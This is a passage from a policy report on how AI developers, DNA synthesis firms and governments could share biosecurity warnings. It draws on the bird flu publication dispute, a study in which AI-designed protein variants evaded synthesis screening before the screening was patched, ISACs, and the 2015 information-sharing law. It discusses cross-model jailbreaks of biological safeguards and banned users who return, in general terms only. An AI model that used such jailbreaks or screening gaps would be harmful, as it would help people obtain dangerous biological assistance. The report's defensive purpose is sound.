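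The revisions account for part of the change. At a U.S. Senate hearing in April, Fauci said that many people had wrongly believed that the altered virus killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Redaction might have let that misunderstanding persist, just as it let one persist about the toxin reported in 2013.

Keim testified that the board had also received new advice from intelligence officials, who briefed it on the risk of misuse and the political effects of the decision. Many members got the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk, and that withholding the papers would probably have bad political consequences. Because the briefing was classified, outsiders cannot check either judgement.

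How much the missing system mattered is less clear. The board did not list it among the majority's reasons. But GBH reported that it was a major one, because the board seemed able only to publish everything or nothing, and CTV News reported that one member said the board would have preferred to keep the papers redacted. The Congressional Research Service noted that the board never said how much weight it gave each factor. The missing system probably had little effect on the decision about Kawaoka's paper, which even the dissenters wanted published. It may have mattered more for Fouchier's paper, where the result would have been reversed if four members had voted differently. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained to the NIH that a flawed review had produced flawed decisions.

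The board still supported restricted sharing. In the same document, it urged the government to create a "practical and secure mechanism" for it quickly, and the dissenters agreed. The board expected that some findings would be too dangerous to publish widely but would be needed by some researchers and health officials.

### Nobody could enforce a restriction

The HHS Secretary accepted the board's new advice in April, according to *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012). The Dutch government had not finished its own review, and CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reported that the government had been looking into using export controls to block Fouchier's paper. Fouchier had not yet sent his revised version to *Science*, because the American journal would then have had a constitutional right to publish it.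 *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, seven to eight months after the board's first review.

The journals held back the papers voluntarily throughout the episode. The board's recommendations were not binding, and HHS had no authority over publishers. HHS had already failed once to persuade a journal not to publish a paper that raised security concerns. *Nature*'s editors announced that they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers in future, while *Science*'s editors supported an international system for sharing such details with people who needed to know. A restricted circle that depended on both journals would have failed as soon as either stopped withholding its paper.

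### A flaw in DNA screening

DNA synthesis firms screen orders against databases of dangerous sequences. AI software can now design new versions of known proteins that may not resemble anything in a database. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington. With his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the university's David Baker, he used AI to generate alternative sequences for a dangerous toxin and sent them to four synthesis companies. Nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

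The researchers brought a paper on the result to the workshop, where Greg McKelvey, who then led biosecurity work at the White House's National Security Council, advised them not to distribute it. His advice was easier to follow than the board's had been in 2011, because no journal was waiting to publish the paper, no government had supplied samples, and the firms that ran the faulty checks were the ones that most needed the details.

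Wittmann, Horvitz and ten co-authors published the full study in *Science* in October 2025. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, the study's summary page, the team used open-source AI software to design variants of proteins of concern and worked with four commercial synthesis companies to test whether the companies' screening tools would flag the variants. Microsoft's page for *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that thousands of variants went undetected. The team and the tools' providers then updated the threat databases, adjusted the software and ran a second trial. Donlon reported on the engineering news site GlobalSpec that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences.

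The remaining 3% still got through, and the 97% seems to cover only the designs most likely to work like the original proteins. The designs were also computer predictions, so it is unclear how the proteins would have behaved in reality. Even so, the result is unusually good evidence that a confidential warning changed something, because the researchers could run the same kind of test before and after the repair. Nobody could do that with Anthropic's warning about the virus platform.

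The patch will not last indefinitely. Integrated DNA Technologies, a synthesis firm that took part, concluded that the industry must keep testing its tools against new designs. The patch also protects only firms that install it. According to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a report from the engineering biology research group EBRC, firms had to demonstrate their screening when they joined the industry's main association but did not have to repeat the test. A firm that joined years ago could therefore have kept its membership without showing that it had fixed this flaw.

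### Tiered access through IBBIS

Some of the study's material was still sensitive after the firms had used it to fix their software, but other scientists needed some of it to check the claims and improve on the work. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, therefore runs tiered access to the data, in which the more hazardous material is harder to obtain.

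Unlike the 2012 Geneva meeting, this arrangement had an organization ready to hold the material and decide who could see it. The researchers could set up the arrangement before they published, and *Science*, whose editors had supported the idea 13 years earlier, published the study. *Nature* might not have done so if its editors still held their 2012 position.

IBBIS also has an easier task than the US government faced. The synthesis firms that took part already have their patch, even if IBBIS turns down an applicant or takes a month to decide. In 2012, a delay could have kept a health laboratory from recognizing a dangerous virus. IBBIS will face a harder test when it has to refuse a scientist from a respectable institution, or when a government demands access for its own experts. It might also face the rule that complicated the bird flu plan. If the data fall under export controls, restricting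 them could cost the researchers their exemption, and sending them abroad could require a licence.

### When a DNA firm refuses a customer

Five large synthesis companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. The consortium had 23 members by 2022, and the Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* estimates that it covers roughly 80% of the industry. In *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the founders promised to check the complete sequence of every gene order against a shared database of regulated pathogens and at least one of the large public databases. Members also screen customers, keep records and follow common guidelines for refusing and reporting orders.

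US government guidance for synthesis firms takes a similar approach. HHS recommends that a firm check the customer and the sequence, and look further if either raises concern. A draft in the Federal Register (2009) added that the firm should consult its government contacts as needed. The guidance is voluntary, though some of it restates firms' existing duties under other rules.

A scientist at a known institute who orders a worrying sequence for vaccine research will probably get it once someone has confirmed the purpose. A firm can refuse an order that the customer cannot explain. Whether to report the order is a separate decision, since a firm might turn a customer away only because the paperwork is incomplete. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, the consortium's protocol includes guidelines for flagging potentially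 problematic orders to authorities. In the United States, that usually means the FBI.

It is unclear how much information a firm normally sends to the FBI. Screening should give the firm the customer's identity, the sequence and the customer's answers to any questions, all of which an investigator would want. The number of reports and their outcomes also seem to be unknown outside the firms and the FBI, so others can't tell whether the FBI receives a few serious warnings a year or many reports about missing paperwork.

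It is even less clear whether one firm can warn another. EBRC's list of members' commitments includes record keeping, order refusal and reporting, legal compliance, and the screening of customers and sequences, but not warning other members about a refused customer. No firm appears to have publicly described giving such a warning. Firms might warn each other informally, or the FBI might alert them, but five firms could also refuse the same customer in turn without any of them knowing about the others' refusals.

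A warning of this kind would need very little hazardous detail. The second firm needs the customer's name, institution and delivery address, and perhaps the general reason for the refusal. It doesn't need the sequence, because it will see that if the customer tries to place the same order there. The danger is mainly to the customer, since a student who filled in a form badly could find that no firm would sell to her. A careful scheme would therefore share only refusals that a trained person had reviewed, remove them after a fixed period and give customers a way to challenge them. The second firm should also treat the warning as a reason to ask questions, and make its own decision about the order.

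### Which AI findings resemble these cases?

The three cases differ most in whether the recipients could repair anything.

| | Bird flu papers | DNA screening flaw | Refused DNA customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the details | The research groups, the journals, the board, officials and a few invited experts | The researchers, the synthesis companies and, later, IBBIS | The firm that refused the order, and any authority it told |
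| Who decided on access | No one had clear authority | The researchers at first, then IBBIS for its data | The firm |
| How long it took | Three months to abandon the plan, and seven to eight from first review to publication | Two years from the first test to the full study | Unknown |
| Was there a fix? | No, though the details could help surveillance | Yes, a software update | Only for that order, since the customer could go elsewhere |

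A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is closest to the screening flaw. The recipients are few and easy to identify, each can repair its own system, and the developer that found the jailbreak can test the repairs. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also already have an agreement, whereas US officials in 2012 were still trying to write the rules after the finding arrived. Outsiders can easily reconstruct some jailbreaks, as they could the bird flu researchers' methods, but this is less of a problem when the secret has to last only until companies finish a repair. Two years would still be far too long for a jailbreak that people were already using, and the comparison fails for models whose weights anyone can download.

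A capability of concern looks more like the bird flu papers. If a developer finds that its model can give dangerous help with biology, it can add safeguards to that model, but it cannot undo the discovery that models can do this. Experts may also disagree about whether the finding would enable anyone to cause harm, as the board did when it split 12 to 6. An AI company has some advantages over the US government in 2012. It can withhold its own test results without asking a journal, and it needs to reach only a few developers and agencies rather than flu laboratories across the world. But some governments with no frontier developer will object, with some justification, that their citizens bear the risk while other countries see the evidence.

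The first of these advantages has a drawback. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish, and so did their journals, which forced the government to decide. A developer with an alarming result usually faces no such pressure. A deadline for deciding who should hear of a finding would create some of that pressure without requiring publication.

Export controls may also cause problems for AI developers. Frontier developers employ people of many nationalities, and a detailed account of a model's biological abilities might include technical information that governments control. A developer that restricts who can see the account may not be able to use the exemption for openly shared research. Companies could avoid much of the licensing delay by finding out which details need a licence, and which staff at other companies may receive them, before they have anything urgent to send.

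A suspicious AI user is most like a customer refused by a DNA synthesis firm, since both can try a competitor, but biology offers little to copy here. The synthesis industry has had common rules for refusing and reporting orders since 2009, but there is no public evidence that other firms find out when one refuses a customer. AI companies are in a weaker position because a synthesis firm at least has a delivery address, while an AI developer may have only a false name and a disguised location.

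## What can be borrowed from cybersecurity's information-sharing centres?

Banks compete at least as hard as AI developers do, but since 1999 they have warned each other about attackers through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), where firms in one sector pool threat information. Many other industries have since set up their own, and in July 2025 the US government proposed one for AI. Few good measurements exist of what ISACs achieve, and some of their most useful features depend on facts about computer attacks that don't hold for biological weapons.

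### How a sector centre works

The idea of information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) dates from May 1998, when President Bill Clinton signed a directive on protecting the systems that the country depends on. According to the Office of Justice Programs, the FBI was to run a centre for assessing threats to infrastructure, and officials were to encourage industry to create an ISAC. The ISAC would gather and analyse information from companies, then pass it to other companies and to the FBI's centre. According to IT Law Wiki's *Presidential Decision Directive 63*, taking part was voluntary and the centres were to sanitize information before distributing it. The directive itself was for official use only, and the White House wrote an unclassified summary for everyone else.

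The best-known centre is the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit owned by its members, which include banks, insurers and payment companies in dozens of countries. Applicants must show that they are real financial firms and agree to rules on handling the information they receive. Fees rise with a firm's size, so large banks pay for much of the work and small ones can join cheaply. The US Treasury also helped early on, committing about $2 million in 2003 to rebuild the centre so that it could reach many more firms.

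Suppose employees at a mid-sized bank receive a convincing email with a malicious attachment. The bank's security staff send FS-ISAC the attachment and the internet address it connects to. They can ask the centre to leave out the bank's name, which many firms prefer because news of an attack alarms customers. An analyst checks that the address is hostile, looks for similar reports from other members and writes a notice, marked with one of the Traffic Light Protocol's labels. The centre sends members the notice, along with the address in a format their security software can read. A bank on another continent may block the address before anyone there has read the notice.

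FS-ISAC also exchanges warnings with government, and it has placed staff with security clearances alongside federal analysts. In September 2012, as attackers began flooding the websites of large US banks with traffic, it raised its threat level for the whole industry from "elevated" to "high". Banks not yet attacked had some time to prepare.

Thousands of firms cannot discuss everything together. In 2016 eight of the largest US banks set up a smaller body, linked to FS-ISAC, to study threats to the whole financial system and work more closely with government. *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (ExecutiveBiz, 2026) reports that eight communications companies, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, formed their own centre in May 2026. Their security chiefs form its board, and a former official of the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs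 it day to day. The centre builds on an older communications ISAC that CISA coordinates. Both groups are about as small as the Frontier Model Forum, so a handful of rivals can evidently support a sharing body.

### BIO-ISAC defends biotechnology firms

BIO-ISAC, founded in 2021, serves drug makers, biomanufacturers, laboratories and other parts of what it calls the bioeconomy. It mainly handles threats to those organizations, such as ransomware that stops a production line, flaws in networked laboratory instruments and the theft of research data. That makes it a less natural home for warnings about AI and biological weapons than it sounds, because when someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, a biotechnology firm is at most an unwitting supplier, not the victim.

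BIO-ISAC's best-known warning came in November 2021, when it announced that malware it called Tardigrade had infected two biomanufacturing sites that year. It described the malware as unusually sophisticated, but some outside analysts examined the technical evidence and concluded that it was a disguised copy of a commercial hacking tool that criminals often use. The disagreement was awkward for a new organization but healthy, because outsiders could check the claim. Few recipients of a warning about a model's biological answers could do the same. An error can last a long time when others cannot check it, as happened after scientists mistakenly reported an untreatable toxin in 2013.

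BIO-ISAC does not appear to share warnings about people who misuse AI models, or about customers whom DNA synthesis firms have refused. It could still help anyone who wanted to send such warnings, because it already has contacts at many biotechnology companies.

### The federal programme's numbers

ISACs publish little that would let outsiders judge whether they prevent attacks. Companies pay to belong, which suggests that they benefit. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a post by IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, notes that people once thought ISACs ineffective, whereas officials now want to create one whenever they see a gap. This is good evidence that ISACs are well regarded, but weaker evidence that they work.

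Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a related federal programme run by CISA, has had closer scrutiny. AIS lets the computers of companies and agencies exchange cyber threat indicators, small pieces of data such as the address of a hostile server. Congress required the programme in a 2015 law on cyber information sharing. AIS is free and involves much less human analysis than an ISAC, so its problems don't necessarily apply to ISACs.

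The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, has reviewed the programme several times. DHS OIG (2020) and DHS OIG (2022) cover the first two periods in the table, The Record reported on the review of the third, and a 2025 DHS OIG report covers the last.

| Period | Participation and volume | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Both rose | The information needed to be better, and the programme needed more staff for training and outreach |
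| 2019–2020 | Federal participants rose by more than 15% and others by 13% | CISA had made limited progress on quality |
| 2020–2022 | Participants fell from 304 to 135, and shared indicators fell by 93% | CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors |
| 2023–2024 | Indicators rose from about 1 million to more than 10 million | One private participant accounted for 89%, and CISA had not settled the programme's future |

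The early growth did not make the information much more useful. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the finding that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". Participants complained mainly about missing context. A security team that receives an address without any account of who used it, or how, has to guess whether to act.

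Both the collapse and the recovery depended heavily on single contributors. CISA blamed part of the 93% fall on one federal partner that had stopped sharing, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, notes that CISA had completed a technical upgrade in March 2022, so better software alone did not keep people in the programme. In 2024 one company produced most of the tenfold increase to 10 million.

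Contributions to a channel for biological warnings would probably be even more uneven than those to cybersecurity centres, because the channel would have so few members. If the Frontier Model Forum publishes how many items its members share, it should also report how many members contributed, because one company could quickly multiply the total by submitting its collection of jailbreaks.

### Free-riding and low-value data

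Economists have long expected members of information-sharing groups to take more than they give. In a 2003 model by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, sharing lets firms reach the same level of security for less money. But without further incentives, each firm tries to benefit from the others' spending while withholding its own information.

Suppose a member bears a burden of *c* in staff time, legal review and embarrassment when it shares a finding, and each of the other members gains *b* from it. In a group of *n*, sharing benefits the group as a whole whenever (*n* − 1)*b* is greater than *c*. But the member that shares bears all of *c* and gets none of that benefit, so it does best by staying silent and reading everyone else's notices. If every member does this, no findings are shared.

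Repeated dealings can solve the problem, because members can exclude or shame a company that never contributes, but only if they notice. If findings arrive independently at a steady average rate, an honest member that averages 20 a year has about a two-in-a-billion chance of finding nothing in a year, so a silent year would be strong evidence of withholding. At an average of one finding a year, that chance rises to 37%, and a silent year would be almost no evidence of withholding.

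Serious biological findings are likely to be rare, so members would need another way to spot free-riders. They could require each company to report on a fixed date what it searched and what it found, even if it found nothing. Few company lawyers would let staff send a false statement to five competitors, but staff can leave a finding unreported without anyone's approval.

Rivalry may make sharing more valuable. In a 2005 model by Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose, firms gain more from sharing security information when customers can easily switch between their products, as chatbot users can. However, their model concerns information about attacks and defences. A biological warning may also reveal to competitors how capable an unreleased AI model is, whereas a bank that shares a malicious email reveals very little about its products.

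More data also isn't necessarily better data. In 2020, Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared the indicators sold by two leading threat intelligence companies, including those for 22 attackers that both claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators for those attackers appeared in both companies' data. The researchers also interviewed 14 professionals who used such services. These customers worried less about the gaps than one might expect and mostly wanted to save their analysts' time.

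The low overlap is a good reason to pool information, since even specialists see only part of an attacker's activity. The interviews suggest that recipients would want a few notices that someone has already checked and explained. A biological channel could provide these more easily than AIS, because it would have so few warnings to send.

### What carries over to biological warnings

The most useful things to copy from information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) are the arrangements they make before anything goes wrong. They vet members, agree on rules for handling shared information, keep a list of people to call, and employ analysts who don't work for any member. The Frontier Model Forum has publicly described only some of these arrangements.

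An analyst who works for the centre could be especially useful for warnings about suspected actors. If two developers each see part of one person's activity, and each part looks harmless on its own, a neutral analyst who receives both can connect them. A biological channel would need analysts who understand biology, investigations and how people use AI models, and it might have to borrow some of them.

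A biological centre would probably handle far fewer warnings than a cybersecurity one. At its 2024 volume, AIS handled about 27,000 indicators a day. Anthropic described five biological cases in a report covering about nine months, and it mentioned warning others about only one. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than five full-time jobs after allowing for holidays and illness, and a biological centre's night desk might get only two calls a year. It would be much cheaper to train the night staff of an organization that already has them and keep them in practice with regular exercises.

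Banks can automate much of their defence because every firewall can block the same hostile address. The closest equivalent for AI is a working jailbreak, which each developer can test on its own model. Payment details and addresses can also help developers recognize a banned user. Most worrying biological conversations have no such marker, because the concern is what the person seems to be trying to do. Someone has to read the conversation and explain why it looks bad, and another person has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

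The recipient of a cybersecurity notice about a hostile address can block it, but there is often no equivalent fix when a model gives unexpectedly good biological help. Each notice about a model should therefore suggest something specific the recipient can do, such as rerunning a test, searching records for certain dates or checking a customer. If the writer can't think of anything, the notice is probably going to the wrong recipient.

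Removing the submitter's name from a report protects a bank because thousands of others could have sent it. In a centre with six rival developers, each recipient would have only five suspects, and a detail such as the model's style, the type of safeguard or the date may point to just one. Anonymity would work better if the centre also took reports from outside testers, cloud companies and independent researchers, because recipients could no longer assume that a developer had sent the report. Members would still do better to rely on limits on how recipients may use the information, because they should expect to be identified.

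A cybersecurity centre can send the address of a criminal's server to thousands of firms because other criminals learn almost nothing from it, and a leak matters mainly because it may warn the attacker. A jailbreak or a model's biological answers can hurt people if they leak, so collecting them in one database would undo much of the benefit of restricting them. The organisation reporting a threat could instead keep the dangerous material and give the centre only a short description, a reference number and the name of someone other members could contact.

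ISACs can cover more than computer attacks. The Space ISAC, which the White House had set up in 2019, covers "all threats and all hazards", according to *Erin Miller*, AIAA's short biography of its director. Purdue University (2020), which took a seat on the centre's board, lists debris and space weather among its concerns. Those subjects are much safer to discuss than biological weapons, but the centre shows that an ISAC can employ different kinds of specialists and include academics in its leadership.

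### The plan for an AI-ISAC

The Trump administration proposed the AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. DHS was to lead, working with CAISI and the White House's cyber director. Cybersecurity Dive reported that day that layoffs at CISA could make such a project harder to manage, and that CAISI's parent agency was also losing researchers.

In October 2025 a private group opened a centre at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida without waiting for the government, according to AI-ISAC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). It could be confused with the separate federal centre that the Action Plan described, which has the same name.

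On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then in charge of CISA's cybersecurity work, said the federal centre was still under discussion. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he described a "pre-decisional memo" with a couple of options for balancing government and industry leadership. He knew of no launch date. The government wanted to avoid copying what companies already had and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, to get the centre right so that the industry would not later feel the need for "a separate, parallel group". In March 2026 CNAS (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, still described the centre as something the administration was calling for.

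The government then created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that people find with AI, under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported in July that the Treasury would manage it with help from CISA and other agencies, and that it was already receiving reports. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* described it as bringing AI developers together with the companies that run essential services, which was part of what the AI-ISAC was for. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said that little was known about what protections companies would get for reporting voluntarily, which might put them off.

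In August an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). The article's title describes its subject as threats from agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. By September companies could choose among federal, state and private schemes for sharing AI-discovered vulnerabilities (the law firm Wiley, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026), so Andersen's worry about parallel groups had largely come true.

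In October Trump announced a task force to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign that CISA was involved. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that a month later the agency was still missing from public discussion of the task force, and that experts thought its absence could hurt the group's work with infrastructure operators. CISA's absence is a bad sign for the AI-ISAC, since a CISA official had been giving the public updates on it.

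When the task force met on 12 November, its vice chair described progress on national standards under which AI developers would disclose safety incidents and exchange cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. As of December 2026, there was no public sign that the federal AI-ISAC had opened or been formally cancelled.

### Does the AI-ISAC's remit reach biology?

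The AI information-sharing centre, as the government has described it, would probably not cover biological threats. The Action Plan wanted it to promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. Read broadly, that could include biological misuse, since healthcare is one of those sectors. But Andersen and the journalists who covered his remarks discussed the centre as a cybersecurity body, with examples such as phishing, malware and flaws in AI models. Those flaws could include a jailbreak that defeats biological safeguards, though mostly because a jailbreak is a flaw in software.

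The Action Plan deals with biological weapons elsewhere. It asks CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also recommends a way for DNA synthesis firms to share data about customers who may be fraudulent or malicious, a kind of warning that the industry's own rules seem to lack. Officials therefore recognized a need to share biological warnings but did not give that job to the AI-ISAC.

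The newer schemes leave the same gap. Gold Eagle handles software vulnerabilities. The private AI-ISAC's announcement covers subjects including undersea and space threats but doesn't mention biology. The task force's standards for reporting safety incidents might eventually cover a biological case, but the reports would go to an authority, and other developers might never hear of them.

### Existing centres or a new one?

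IT-ISAC opposed a new AI-ISAC soon after the government proposed it. It argued that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing and customized malware don't have their own centres either. An ISAC is supposed to look at every threat to its members and help them decide which matter most. IT-ISAC already had forums for discussing AI threats, other centres were watching them too, and each understood its own sector. Government agencies could already send these centres sensitive intelligence about AI threats through established channels.

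IT-ISAC had an interest in the outcome, since a new centre could compete with it for members and attention. Its last point is still hard to answer, because a new organization cannot make an agency share what it prefers to keep. Michael Daniel, formerly President Obama's cyber coordinator, was more tentative when CyberScoop asked him about Gold Eagle. He thought existing channels could handle some AI threats and that "phishing is still phishing" might prove right, but that AI might also change the threat enough to need something different.

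Supporters of a new centre can reply that AI threats cross every sector, whereas existing ISACs each defend one. Frontier developers also see things that the victims don't. CNAS cites an attack that Anthropic discovered through its own monitoring as evidence that AI companies and government need to share information. A dedicated centre would give them a formal way to do so. Existing arrangements partly meet this need. For example, CISA published a playbook in January 2025 to guide AI companies through sharing incident information voluntarily. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) prefers a fusion centre, where people from several organizations would analyse threats together.

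IT-ISAC's argument against creating another information-sharing scheme is convincing for AI-enabled computer attacks, because its members and the government were already exchanging that kind of information and there were too many new schemes by late 2026. The argument fails for biology because no existing centre shares warnings about AI biological threats between developers and government agencies. IT-ISAC bases its case on its experience with cyber threats, BIO-ISAC defends biotechnology firms against hackers, and the Frontier Model Forum has no government members.

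Sharing warnings does not require a large new institution, because there would be few of them. The companies also don't have to wait for the government's memo. President Obama's order (Federal Register, 2015) encouraged organizations that do the same work as an ISAC but aren't tied to one industry. Their members can organize around a shared threat, so AI developers and DNA synthesis firms could form one themselves.

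## Which laws protect or deter a company that passes a warning on?

Even in a small organization of AI developers and DNA synthesis firms, members' lawyers would worry that a warning could lead to a lawsuit or an antitrust investigation, or become public through a records request. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the U.S. law that deals most directly with these worries. Congress wrote it to help companies warn each other and the government about computer attacks, so it protects a warning about AI and biology only if the warning also describes a threat to a computer system or a weakness in one.

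### What the 2015 Act protects

The 2015 Act covers cyber threat indicators, which describe or identify a threat or weakness, and defensive measures, such as a filter that blocks an attack. It lets a company share either with another company or the federal government despite any other law, if the purpose is cybersecurity. Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules. Competitors who exchange indicators to deal with a cybersecurity threat do not violate federal antitrust law or state antitrust laws consistent with it.

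Indicators sent to a federal agency are exempt from public-records requests, and the sender keeps its trade-secret protection. Governments may not use them to regulate the sender's lawful activities, but may use them in writing cybersecurity rules. These protections partly answer the Frontier Model Forum's argument that companies share less when they fear a penalty. However, the U.S. Code still allows disclosure in a criminal prosecution where another law requires it, so a jailbreak that helped to convict someone might have to be disclosed to the defence.

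The Act also legally requires a company that receives an indicator to obey any lawful limits the sender placed on sharing or using it. Traffic Light Protocol labels do not create this legal duty on their own.

Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) argues that these protections let companies share without fear of "costly, crippling litigation". The law firm credits the Act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked US telecommunications networks. Wiley Rein advises companies in this field, and the Salt Typhoon example does not show how much companies would have shared without the Act.

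To qualify for these protections, a company must remove any personal information it knows to be unrelated to the threat before sharing an indicator. If it sends the indicator to the federal government electronically, it must generally use a system run by the Department of Homeland Security to be protected from lawsuits. An email straight to CAISI, which is part of the Department of Commerce, would probably not qualify.

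The Homeland Security system is badly suited to hazardous information. The U.S. Code requires everything that arrives through the system to go automatically to all the "appropriate" federal bodies, which it lists as the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Automatic sharing makes sense for the address of a hostile server, but it would send a working biological jailbreak to seven large organizations before anyone had decided which of them needed it.

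The Act creates no duty to share an indicator, or to warn others or act after receiving one. It also bars federal agencies from withholding indicators from a company until the company shares some of its own, so they cannot use that condition to discourage free-riding.

### Four findings, tested against the definition

The indicators defined in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) include security vulnerabilities, methods of defeating a security control, harm caused by an incident, and any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat that a company may legally disclose. These terms have narrow meanings. A security control, for example, protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its information.

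A jailbreak that gets past a filter on biological answers defeats a security control in the ordinary sense, but it may not meet the legal definition, because the filter mainly protects people outside the system rather than the system itself. A lawyer could reasonably argue that a jailbroken model has lost its integrity because it no longer behaves as its developer intended, though a court might reject that interpretation. A jailbreak that made a model reveal another customer's files would fit the definition much more easily.

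The antitrust exemption is harder to obtain than the protection from lawsuits. A company can claim protection from lawsuits for describing a vulnerability, but the exemption applies only to exchanges that help deal with a cybersecurity threat. The Act's definition of a threat excludes any action that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, and jailbreaking a chatbot through an ordinary subscription may do no more than that. Two developers who discussed such a case might therefore be safe from a user's lawsuit and still have no antitrust exemption.

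A biological capability score describes what a model can do when it works as designed. It reveals no vulnerability or attack, so the Act almost certainly does not cover it. A score for an unreleased model may also look like information about future competitive planning, which the Act gives competitors no permission to exchange.

If a user has broken into an account or tampered with a model, his identity may count as an attribute of a threat under the Act, and the company would not have to remove it as unrelated personal information. A user who openly asks for help with a weapon has not attacked a computer system, so the Act doesn't cover his name. It is less clear whether the Act covers the operator of the virus platform that Anthropic reported, because returning after a ban might be unauthorized access or only a breach of the terms of service.

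Questions in a hazardous test set that measure a model's biological knowledge are not indicators. A set of prompts for finding gaps in a filter has a better claim to protection, as a defensive measure that detects vulnerabilities, but only if the filter counts as a security control.

| Finding | Does the 2015 Act cover it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Arguably | The filter protects people, not the computer system |
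| Biological capability score | Almost certainly not | It describes an ability, not an attack or a flaw |
| Suspected user's identity | Only if the user attacked or tampered with a system | Breaking consumer terms of service is not enough |
| Hazardous test set | Mostly not | Only tests of safeguards resemble a defensive measure |

The Act addresses biological weapons only in its rules on how the government may use an indicator it has received. Federal agencies may use an indicator to prevent a specific threat of death, including the use of a weapon of mass destruction. If files that a hacker had stolen showed that he was planning a biological attack, the FBI could act on them. The Act does not protect a company that passes on a warning when its only evidence is a conversation about a biological weapon.

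A finding outside the definition can still be shared legally, because the Act does not restrict other lawful disclosures, including reports of suspected crimes. But the sender must rely on ordinary law for protection, and to withhold the finding from a journalist, an agency would need a different exemption, such as the one for confidential business information.

### The Act keeps expiring

Congress wrote the 2015 Act to last ten years, until 30 September 2025. The Act then lapsed until 12 November, when a funding law revived it through 30 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). It lapsed again until 3 February, when President Trump signed a retroactive extension through September 2026. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that this law changed only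 the end date and left the definitions as they were.

Congress renewed the Act again in September 2026, but only until 11 December. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that the extension was part of a stopgap funding bill. Industry associations had warned that Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities found with AI, depended on the Act's protections.

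On 1 November, 35 business associations asked Congress to extend the cyber information-sharing law for ten years. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), the House had included such an extension in its annual defence bill, and the Senate had failed in July to open debate on its own version. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the Senate's version contains no extension. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to limit the agency CISA, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. The administration has asked for a simple extension.

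At the start of December 2026, Congress had no agreement on government funding after the 11th, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* (2026). CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another stopgap looked inevitable. The recent renewals have all come in funding laws, so the next one probably will too.

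Material that companies share while the Act is in force stays protected after it expires. A company that shares during a gap gets that protection only if Congress renews the law retroactively, as it did in February. This makes the Act a weak basis for a channel that might carry one urgent biological warning a year, because that warning could easily come during a gap.

### Why exchanges between rivals raise antitrust questions

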